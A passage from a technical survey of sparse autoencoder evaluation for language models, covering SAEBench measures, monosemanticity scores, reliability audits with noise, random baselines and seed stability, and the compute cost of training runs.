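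For absorption, SAEBench adapts the first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues so that it works in late layers and includes cases where the main latent still fires weakly. A calculation replaces the silencing of latents. A latent's contribution to "starts with S" is its activation multiplied by the part of its arrow that lies along the probe's direction. For each word that the probe classifies correctly and on which the main latents supply less than the full amount,

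absorption = (contribution of other latents) / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

If the main latent supplies 0.6 and a latent for "short" supplies 0.4, absorption on that word is 40%. The original measure would have counted it as zero. The new measure is more sensitive, but it doesn't include a causal test. With the benchmark's settings, it also counts any latent that adds to the probe's direction, however slightly, so its values can't be compared with the older rates.

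### Changing latents and watching the effect

RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from earlier work, tests whether separate latents hold separate facts. The model knows that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. The researchers copy the values of some latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", and let the model continue. Ideally it now places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. They train a mask on 7,000 examples to choose which latents to copy, and then compute

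RAVEL score = ½ × (share of intended changes that succeed + share of other facts that survive)

The facts concern cities and Nobel Prize winners. The score depends on the model's own answers, so it is good evidence about causal roles, but it is weaker evidence about single latents because the mask may select many of them.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender as well as profession. The researchers then set to zero the 20 latents most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated.

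SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the properly trained classifier reaches 95%, SCR is 15/35, or 0.43. The autoencoder scores well only if a few latents hold most of the information about gender and little about profession.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several classes. The researchers train one classifier per class, such as accountants, architects or dentists, then zero the latents that matter most to one classifier.

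TPP = (average fall in accuracy for the targeted class) − (average fall for the other classes)

If probe accuracy fell by 20 percentage points for accountants and 3 for the others, the TPP score would be 0.17. SCR and TPP take little compute because the language model never has to run on the altered activations. For the same reason, they measure how the autoencoder divides up information but not whether the language model uses it in that form.

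The benchmark's eighth measure, unlearning, tests whether setting latents linked to biology to negative values makes the model get questions about dangerous biology wrong while keeping at least 99% of its original performance on other subjects. Gemma 2 2B could answer only one of the available question sets well enough for the test to be informative.

### The SAEBench comparison

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to around 1,000. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order each time. Earlier sections describe six of the designs. The seventh, p-annealing, gradually changes the L1 penalty during training so that it behaves more like a count of active latents. The table ranks the designs for Gemma 2 2B at the largest width.

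| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK, then TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing, ReLU |
| Absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP | Matryoshka best at the usual L0 values, ReLU worst |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka best at the usual L0 values; ReLU best of all at an L0 above 200 |
| Unlearning | ReLU comparable to the newer designs |

The Matryoshka design ranks fifth on loss recovered but first on five of the eight measures. It leads the other designs by 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption. This is the best evidence so far that a change to training can separate concepts better in a real language model, and that reconstruction scores would not have shown the improvement. Similarly, gated autoencoders recover more of the loss than p-annealing but do worse on absorption.

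The Matryoshka design leads mainly at L0 values between 40 and 200, and above that it is often no better than the others. On Pythia-160M its advantage on SCR disappears. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. This is plausible, but it means that the ranking depends largely on results from one layer of one model. Sparse probing hardly separates the designs, and Gao and colleagues had already found a similar measure noisy.

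Whether a wider autoencoder is better also depends on the measure. Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 improved automated interpretation scores and loss recovered for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka. So in a wider autoencoder the typical latent is easier to describe, but a given concept is more likely to be split across several latents. The same trends appeared in Gemma Scope autoencoders with up to a million latents.

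The best level of sparsity also depends on the measure. A low L0 often helps interpretation scores, while TPP and RAVEL scores are best at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, somewhat below the value of around 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated by looking for mixed features. Karvonen's group avoids combining the eight measures into a single score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

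### Scores for monosemanticity itself

Four newer scores try to measure directly how far a latent sticks to one concept.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare how a latent's activations are distributed for different concepts, such as news about sport and news about business. Their concept separability score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For k equally weighted concepts,

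separability = √( (entropy of the pooled activations − average entropy within each concept) / log₂ k )

For example, a binary latent might fire on 90% of sport texts and 10% of business texts. It is then on for half of the pooled texts, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Within each topic, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The score is √(1 − 0.47), or 0.73. It would be 0 if the latent fired equally often on both topics, and 1 if it fired on every sport text and no business text.

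The real calculation uses the full range of activation values, which makes its notion of monosemanticity unusual. A latent that always had the value 2 on sport and 5 on business would also score 1, although it fires on both. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because the latent's activations still show which concept is present. The definition is reasonable for editing the model but poor for inferring what a latent means from the fact that it is active.

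The Feature Monosemanticity Score of Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, also penalises a concept for being spread over several latents. They train a decision tree, a classifier that splits examples on one latent at a time, to recognise a labelled concept. This gives three quantities:

- capacity: the accuracy of the best single latent
- local score: 2 × (accuracy of the best latent − accuracy of the best remaining latent once that one is removed)
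- global score: 1 − the average gain in accuracy as further latents are added

The final score is capacity × (local score + global score) / 2. In a public autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, the best latent was 75% accurate and the next best was 70% accurate, so the local score was only 0.10. The global score was 0.79. These give a final score of about a third, and Härle and colleagues report 0.34. A perfect latent would score 1. If no latent carried any information about the concept, the score would be 0.25, because every accuracy would be 50%, making the local score 0 and the global score 1. A score of 0.34 is therefore very low. To raise the score, Härle and colleagues train chosen latents on labelled concepts, but this gives up the aim of discovering concepts without labels.

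The other two scores need no labels. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, take the images on which a latent fires and measure how alike they are. A separate image model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two images is the cosine between their lists. The MonoSemanticity score averages the similarities over all pairs, weighted by how strongly the latent fires on both images:

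score = (sum of weight × similarity) / (sum of weights), where weight = activation on image 1 × activation on image 2

The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but the accompanying text describes this weighted average. Suppose a latent has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two pictures of parrots and 0.2 on a picture of a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the ruler. The score is 0.65. If the latent's activation on the ruler were 1, the score would be 0.35. When people chose the more coherent of two sets of images, they agreed with the score 79% of the time, and 94% of the time when the two scores were furthest apart. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds class purity, the share of a latent's images that belong to its most common class. Unlike the score, class purity uses labels.

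The weakness of the MonoSemanticity score is its dependence on the image model. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, show that two images have an average cosine of 0.52 in the model CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3. Using CLIP to compare images therefore raises every latent's score. Their Tversky score, published in July 2026, compares images by the autoencoder's own latents instead. A latent counts as active on an image if its value is above its average during training, and

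similarity = (latents active on both images) / (latents active on at least one of them)

If the first image activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and the second activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and branches, the similarity is 3/5. A latent's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it.

| Score | Needs concept labels | Needs an outside model | Tested on |
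|---|---|---|---|
| Concept separability | Yes | No | Language models |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | Yes | No, only a small classifier | Language models |
| MonoSemanticity score | No | Yes, an image model | Vision-language models |
| Tversky score | No | No | Image and vision-language models |

Both label-free scores are computed only from inputs on which the latent fires, so they don't measure how often it fails to fire when its concept is present, and absorption need not lower them. They also tend to be higher for narrow concepts. A latent that responded to everything red would fire on cars, apples and flags, which look different and activate different latents, so it would score badly despite having one meaning. Filus and Pokuciński describe their score as a proxy, suited to natural images in which related concepts tend to appear together.

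### Latents compared with the model's own units

Fereidouni and colleagues applied the separability score to Gemma 2 2B and public JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope, using five labelled datasets. Their "neurons" are single entries of the residual stream, which are a fairly easy baseline to beat because no ReLU or similar function acts on those entries one at a time.

| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Named entities |
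|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own entries | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 16,000 latents, L0 116 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 16,000 latents, L0 285 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 93 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 197 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The latents scored higher than the model's own entries in every case. Part of the gap may arise because the calculation gives a score of 1 to any unit that is active for only one of the dataset's concepts. Sparse latents can easily meet this condition, while entries of the residual stream are practically always active. A second comparison, which doesn't use this rule, also favors the latents. Among the 80 units with the highest average activity for each part of speech, about 38% were shared by all four parts of speech in the original model, compared with about 18%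 in the autoencoder with 16,000 latents, which is still a lot of overlap.

Autoencoders with more latents probably separate concepts better, as Fereidouni and colleagues conclude, but by less than their main comparison suggests. That comparison doesn't establish the effect of width, since the wider autoencoder is also sparser, and a lower L0 raises the score at either width. The wider autoencoder with an L0 of 197 scores below the narrower one with an L0 of 116 on three of the five datasets. At an L0 of 197, the wider autoencoder scores above the narrower one's interpolated scores on three datasets and slightly below them on two.

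They also tested whether separability helps in removing a concept from the model. Their method estimates, for each activation value, the probability that the target concept produced it, and reduces the activation by that fraction. If a value of 4 has a 75% probability of coming from a sport text, it becomes 1. They scored each removal by the fall in the model's accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on the others. For news topics, the score was 0.35 with the model's own entries, 0.58 with 16,000 latents and 0.60 with 65,000, using the sparser autoencoder at each width. For encyclopedia categories, it was 0.11, 0.31 and 0.40. Across all datasets and autoencoders, removal was more selective with latents than with the model's own entries in 38 of 40 comparisons.

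The advantage of latents depends on this careful method. When the researchers simply set the most active latents to zero, latents beat the original entries in only 19 of 40 comparisons. For parts of speech, accuracy fell as much on the other categories as on the target. On an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the careful method removed concepts more selectively with latents than with the original entries on four of five datasets. But using latents raised perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts text in general, by 1.3 to 7.1, compared with 0.03 to 0.27 for the original entries.

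Separability had a correlation of 0.77 with how selectively the partial methods removed a concept. This is encouraging, but the calculation pools latents with the original entries, so some of the correlation just reflects that latents do better on both measures. It is therefore weaker evidence that separability can be used to distinguish a good autoencoder from a mediocre one.

In CLIP, the gap between latents and original neurons is even larger on the MonoSemanticity score. Pach and colleagues report that the best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.73 in BatchTopK autoencoders with no more latents than the layer has neurons. With 64 times as many latents, the best score was 1.00. This further rise is harder to interpret than the gap at equal width, because the maximum over more latents tends to be higher even if the typical latent is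 no better.

### Sparsity and training time

Filus and Pokuciński trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, with 10, 32 or 64 active latents (k) and two, four or eight times as many latents as dimensions. TopK autoencoders with k = 10 had clearly higher Tversky scores than those with a larger k. BatchTopK scores were lower and varied less with k.

In CLIP, the TopK autoencoders that scored high at k = 10 also lost information useful for classifying images. A classifier trained on the original activations classified 90% of test images correctly, but one trained on these autoencoders' latents managed only 68 to 72%. With k = 64, the figure was about 87%. Very sparse latents can look coherent partly because the autoencoder has dropped information that would have complicated them.

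Autoencoders with higher average scores also allowed cleaner removal of a concept. When the researchers deleted the single latent most important for a class, the resulting fall in accuracy correlated with the Tversky score at 0.72 to 0.84, depending on the model, and with the MonoSemanticity score at 0.72 to 0.88. A small k tends to raise both the scores and the effect of deleting a latent, so these correlations may largely reflect differences in sparsity.

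Over 25 passes through the training data, the Tversky score of the DINOv3 autoencoders rose at first, then fell and levelled off, while that of the BLIP2 autoencoders declined from the start. Nobody has used this score to test whether language models behave similarly. If they do, training an autoencoder for longer could improve its reconstructions while making its latents less coherent.

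## Checks on the measures: noise, random baselines and repeated training

A score may fall during training, as the Tversky score did, because the latents are getting worse or because the score is a poor measure. To find out which, researchers have scored the same autoencoder several times, scored autoencoders with random parts, and repeated the training from different random starting points. Several of the measures used for the results so far did badly in these tests.

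### An audit of SAEBench

In May 2026 David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined six SAEBench scores: automated interpretation, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, sparse probing and sae-probes. The last is a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its classifiers more carefully. The paper leaves out the absorption score, which measures one fault rather than overall quality.

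To measure noise, Chanin scored one public Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents five times, using different random seeds. The seed decides, for example, which latents the interpretation test samples. The autoencoder was the same each time, so any difference between the five scores was noise. The table gives the noise as the standard deviation divided by the average. The last column gives the smallest gap between two autoencoders, each scored once, that is unlikely to be chance:

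smallest reliable gap = 2.78 × √2 × standard deviation

The √2 accounts for the noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the usual 95% cut-off when the noise is estimated from only five scores.

| Score | Average | Noise | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
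| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

On TPP with 50 latents zeroed, one autoencoder would have to score almost twice as high as another for a single comparison to be reliable. SCR is also noisy, but not enough to explain the Matryoshka design's lead of 30 to 40% in SAEBench. With 20 latents zeroed, SCR averaged 0.26 on this autoencoder, so a lead of that size would be about 0.08 to 0.10, which is above the smallest reliable gap of about 0.03.

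SCR and TPP have worse problems than noise. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B and scored them at intervals. Scores for interpretation, RAVEL and both kinds of probing improved during training. SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents zeroed got worse in all four autoencoders, and SCR scores with the standard 10 zeroed also got worse in both BatchTopK autoencoders.

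Chanin assumes that training improves an autoencoder, and therefore takes this as a fault in the scores. That assumption may be wrong, but the third test doesn't depend on it. The test uses 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and measures the rank correlation between an autoencoder's score and how well it matches the true directions (its MCC). The correlation would be 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for a useless one.

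| Score | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the kind of concept |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | −0.03 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | −0.64 |

With 500 latents zeroed, SCR tends to rank better autoencoders lower, possibly because a good autoencoder holds the unwanted feature in very few latents, so most of the 500 carry something else. Even with 10 latents zeroed, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation varied from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the artificial features fire, although each variant had only five trained autoencoders. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

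Sparse probing did much better, but with 16 latents its scores were too close to the maximum to separate most of the autoencoders. Nearly every trained autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so nobody can check them this way.

### What the audit means for small gains

Most new designs are small changes to older ones, so a useful measure has to detect small differences. Chanin trained four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed only in how many nested sizes they used at each training step, and repeated the training of each with three seeds. The analysis split the variation in each of 34 measures into the share due to the design and the share due to the seed or to when the autoencoder was scored. The design accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven measures, and pure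 noise would reach that level less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven are basic statistics: squared error, explained variance, the cosine between activation and reconstruction, and the share of live latents. The other three are RAVEL and sae-probes with one and with five latents.

On nine of the 34 measures, including SCR with 10 latents zeroed and sparse probing with one latent, a different version won with each of the three seeds. Random picks would give three different winners 38% of the time, so those results are no better than guesses. The four versions may separate concepts equally well, in which case the measures should not distinguish them, but a researcher who had trained each version only once would still have seen a winner.

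If a paper trains each design only once, a reported gain of a point or two may therefore be due to luck. For example, the slightly lower SCR scores of aligned training on Gemma 2 2B are weak evidence against it. The fall in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 with the Matryoshka design is far too large to be luck, although nobody has audited the absorption measure in the same way. Without SCR and TPP, the Matryoshka design's lead in SAEBench depends on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and sparse probing scores hardly differed between designs.

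Chanin also scored a Gemma Scope autoencoder after shuffling its decoder, so that each latent still fired on the same tokens but was paired with the wrong decoder direction. Both probing scores and the interpretation score stayed the same, because they depend only on when latents fire. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. So sae-probes, the most reliable measure in the audit, can't detect a decoder that is entirely wrong.

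### Autoencoders with random parts

A second control in the audit had random weights throughout, with its threshold set to give the usual L0. Its interpretation score was 0.69, against 0.79 for the real autoencoder. That is no better than a scorer could do by always answering "inactive". So a wholly random autoencoder does fail the test. Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test by making only one part random and training the rest:

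- In the frozen decoder, the arrows are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the arrows start at random and can turn, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder, the patterns that latents look for are random and never change, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the usual measures detect learned features, fully trained autoencoders should beat all three baselines by a wide margin. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The causal editing figures are RAVEL scores.

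| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match full training, but no single baseline reaches all three of the scores they cite. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, against 0.90 for full training, and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72. The team drew the frozen decoder's arrows to vary in the same directions as real activations, so they weren't purely random. With arrows drawn evenly from all directions, probing fell to 0.67 and explained variance to 0.43.

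"Match" is also too strong a word for most of the results. Full training had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. The comparisons covered two designs and three layers of two language models. In two of the three layers, the editing test is not very informative because the results are close to 0.5, the score for an edit that changes no facts. Such an edit would preserve every fact that should survive but make none of the intended changes. Full training scored between 0.51 and 0.53 in these layers, and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52.

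Chanin's shuffled decoder helps explain the other columns. Probing and interpretation scores depend only on the encoder, so a trained encoder should do well on them even with a random decoder. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for these measures, and its probing accuracy was 0.64. Guessing gives 0.50, so random patterns achieved about 60% of full training's gain over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that, with tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had interpretation scores above 0.7. Training improves on these results, but much of a typical score comes from having so many latents to choose from.

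The soft-frozen decoder is the most striking baseline and also the most open to dispute, because a cosine limit of 0.8 leaves a good deal of room to learn. Let r be an arrow's starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it. Training can turn the arrow as far as

0.8r + 0.6f

which still has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This arrow has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the arrow can come to resemble the feature about 30 times more closely than chance would explain. The encoder has no limit at all and can learn to fire exactly when f is present.

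Korznikov and colleagues defend the limit by calculating that a random arrow has practically no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of any given feature. This shows that no latent can point exactly along the feature, but a latent can still contain much of it. Their experiment with tighter limits is a better defence. At a limit of 0.95, the sideways part of an arrow can be no more than 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing only fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Editing with the fully frozen decoder stayed close to 0.5, so high editing scores require some learned direction, but surprisingly little.

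The idea for this baseline came from watching ordinary training. After 5% of the steps, a JumpReLU autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely changed. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that autoencoders gain much of their accuracy by selecting well among nearly random directions. They present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on autoencoders, and suggest that anyone proposing a new design should report how far it beats the three baselines on each measure.

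### Autoencoders trained on random models

Another way to remove learned features is to randomise the language model but not the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*; revised January 2026). In one version they replaced every weight with noise of the same mean and spread as the trained weights. In another they used the models before any training. They then trained TopK autoencoders on each version and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder.

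In the largest model, interpretation scores for trained and random versions overlapped at most layers. The gap was larger in the smallest model, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that these scores separate trained from random one-layer models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual input vector in a trained model with new random numbers every time the token occurred, and scores fell almost to chance.

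The control suggests where the high scores come from. In a random model, the word "Paris" still enters as the same vector every time, and random layers don't erase it. If an activation is the sum of two features a and b, multiplying by a random matrix W gives

W(a + b) = Wa + Wb

which is again a sum of two features, with new arrows. An autoencoder can find those arrows and learn a latent for "Paris", and a language model can describe that latent easily. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues random networks appeared to preserve this structure or even make it sparser.

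A simple statistic did distinguish trained models from random ones. For each latent, the team used entropy to measure how evenly its activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a latent that fires on only one token and rises as the latent responds to more. It increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. So autoencoders do find something extra in trained models, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The interpretation score does not reflect this difference because a latent for a single token is at least as easy to describe as one for an idea. A high score therefore supports only the claim that a latent has a simple description, which is the weakest sense of "monosemantic".

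### Different seeds, different latents

A latent that stands for something in the model should reappear when another autoencoder is trained on the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of TopK autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent with one in the other run to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. A latent counts as shared if both pairings agree and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

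Two runs on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, two runs shared 30%. Adding runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly, and across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one run appeared in none of the others. Shared latents had better interpretation scores on average, but many unshared ones were also clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest available match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Any single run therefore misses concepts that another would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders provide a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

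Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as a standard quality measure, since otherwise they have to start interpreting latents again with every new autoencoder. They measure consistency with the MCC described earlier, but compare two trained autoencoders with each other instead of comparing one with the true features. On Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents reached 0.80.

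The average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with the figure of 42%, because the 42% is a share of latents. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and half had 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half the latents would pass the 0.7 threshold. The 0.80 is also a best case, since Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The count changes with the definitions used. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses Paulo and Belrose's criterion, but counts a latent as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1.

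The largest study of the question is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an arrow whose cosine with the latent's own arrow was at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table shows how the result depends on the sparsity rule.

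| Rule | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

BatchTopK was practically the same as TopK. The newer rules therefore reconstruct activations better but give less reproducible latents. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on both artificial data and Pythia-160M. Part of the disagreement may be because their ReLU autoencoders had many latents that almost never fired, and rare latents were the least consistent in every design. On balance, the evidence favors the other two studies, but neither tuned its settings for consistency as Song and colleagues did.

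Stability is better than automated interpretation at distinguishing a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents were stable, but latents could still have high interpretation scores.

### Error or several good descriptions

An unstable latent might be an error from one training run, or it might belong to one of several equally good ways of describing the same activations. Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a circle, and the autoencoder represents them with three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart. These latents reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time, however the set is rotated. If a second run learns the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees, each has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart. No latent then counts as shared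 between the runs, even though both sets reconstruct the activations equally well.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The vectors of unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and the main directions of the unstable group in one run accounted for the unstable group in another run almost as well as that group's own main directions did. The individual vectors therefore changed between runs but covered nearly the same space. The team reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

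Spare latents can also make training runs disagree even when each run closely matches the true features. Song and colleagues gave autoencoders 160 latents for 80 artificial features. Each run matched the true features with an MCC of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The comparison with the true features uses only the best latent for each feature, whereas the comparison between runs also includes the surplus latents, which differ from run to run. With only 80 latents for 800 features, the match with the true features fell to 0.75 and the match between runs to 0.60, and here the disagreement did reflect a failure to find the features.

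Language models probably involve both situations. Rare features get few latents or none, and Song and colleagues found that the rarest latents on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents were also rarer than the stable ones, and they tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, against 11% for stable latents, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

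The shared-space explanation is therefore plausible for part of the instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown it for every unstable latent. Paulo and Belrose offer a less favourable explanation, in which the training loss has many local minima and each run settles in a different one. Both explanations could be true, since some of those minima may be equally good and others worse. In either case, drawing conclusions from a single unstable latent is risky. If the shared-space explanation is right, the group of latents still carries reliable information.

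One practical response is to combine runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did. They pooled the latents of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting autoencoder. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Its interpretation score rose from 0.82 to 0.85 and its probing accuracy from 0.66 to 0.67, while SCR and TPP fell slightly. Going by Chanin's noise figures for a GPT-2 autoencoder, the changes in interpretation and TPP are larger than scoring noise, but those in probing accuracy and SCR are not. Producing one autoencoder this way requires first training several.

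Reproducible latents are not necessarily correct either. ReLU autoencoders were by far the most stable in this study, but they had the worst absorption in SAEBench.

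## What a training run costs and how the cost has been cut

Combining several runs, or even repeating one with a new seed, is practical only if a single run takes little compute. A run uses computing resources in four steps: running the studied model to obtain activations, storing them or streaming them into training, training the autoencoder, and labeling and scoring its latents. Published reports usually give a figure for only one or two of these steps, but simple arithmetic is enough to estimate most of the rest.

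### One autoencoder

For activations of size d and an autoencoder with m latents, the encoder and the decoder each have d × m weights, or 2dm together. Training takes about 6 FLOPs (single additions or multiplications) per weight for each token. Two of them apply the weight, and the other four work out how to change it and pass the error back. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, use this rule, which gives

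training FLOPs = 12 × d × m × number of tokens

Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with d = 2,304 and m = 73,728. Each has about 340 million weights, and training it takes 2.0 billion FLOPs per token, or 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs over 500 million tokens. Each run took about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

Generating the activations takes about as much compute again. Running a model forward takes roughly 2 FLOPs per weight per token, and only the layers up to the one under study have to run. Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion weights, but about 0.6 billion of them form a table of token vectors, which needs only a lookup. The other 2 billion are spread over 26 layers, and reaching layer 12 uses about half of them. Each token therefore takes another 2.0 billion FLOPs, and the whole run comes to about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

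A FLOP count gives a lower limit on training time. An A100 can in theory do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so these runs used about 15% of its capacity, even if the 12 hours include generating the activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that they used 51% of the capacity of eight Google TPUv3 chips, which processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day.

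Memory can limit the size of an autoencoder before computing time does. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two running averages for every weight, in addition to the weight and its gradient. At 32-bit precision, that takes 16 bytes per weight, or 5.4 GB in the worked case. An autoencoder with a million latents on Gemma 2 9B would need 120 GB, more than the 80 GB on the largest A100. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) deal with this by splitting each large autoencoder across several GPUs, while every GPU holds its own copy of the language model to generate activations.

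### From one run to many

A thorough study of Gemma 2 2B might train 234 autoencoders, one for each combination of 26 layers, three widths (18,432, 36,864 and 73,728 latents) and three seeds. The table gives the cost if each trains on the same 500 million tokens.

| | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Training all 234 autoencoders | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Activations, generated anew for each autoencoder | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
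| Activations, generated once for all layers | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

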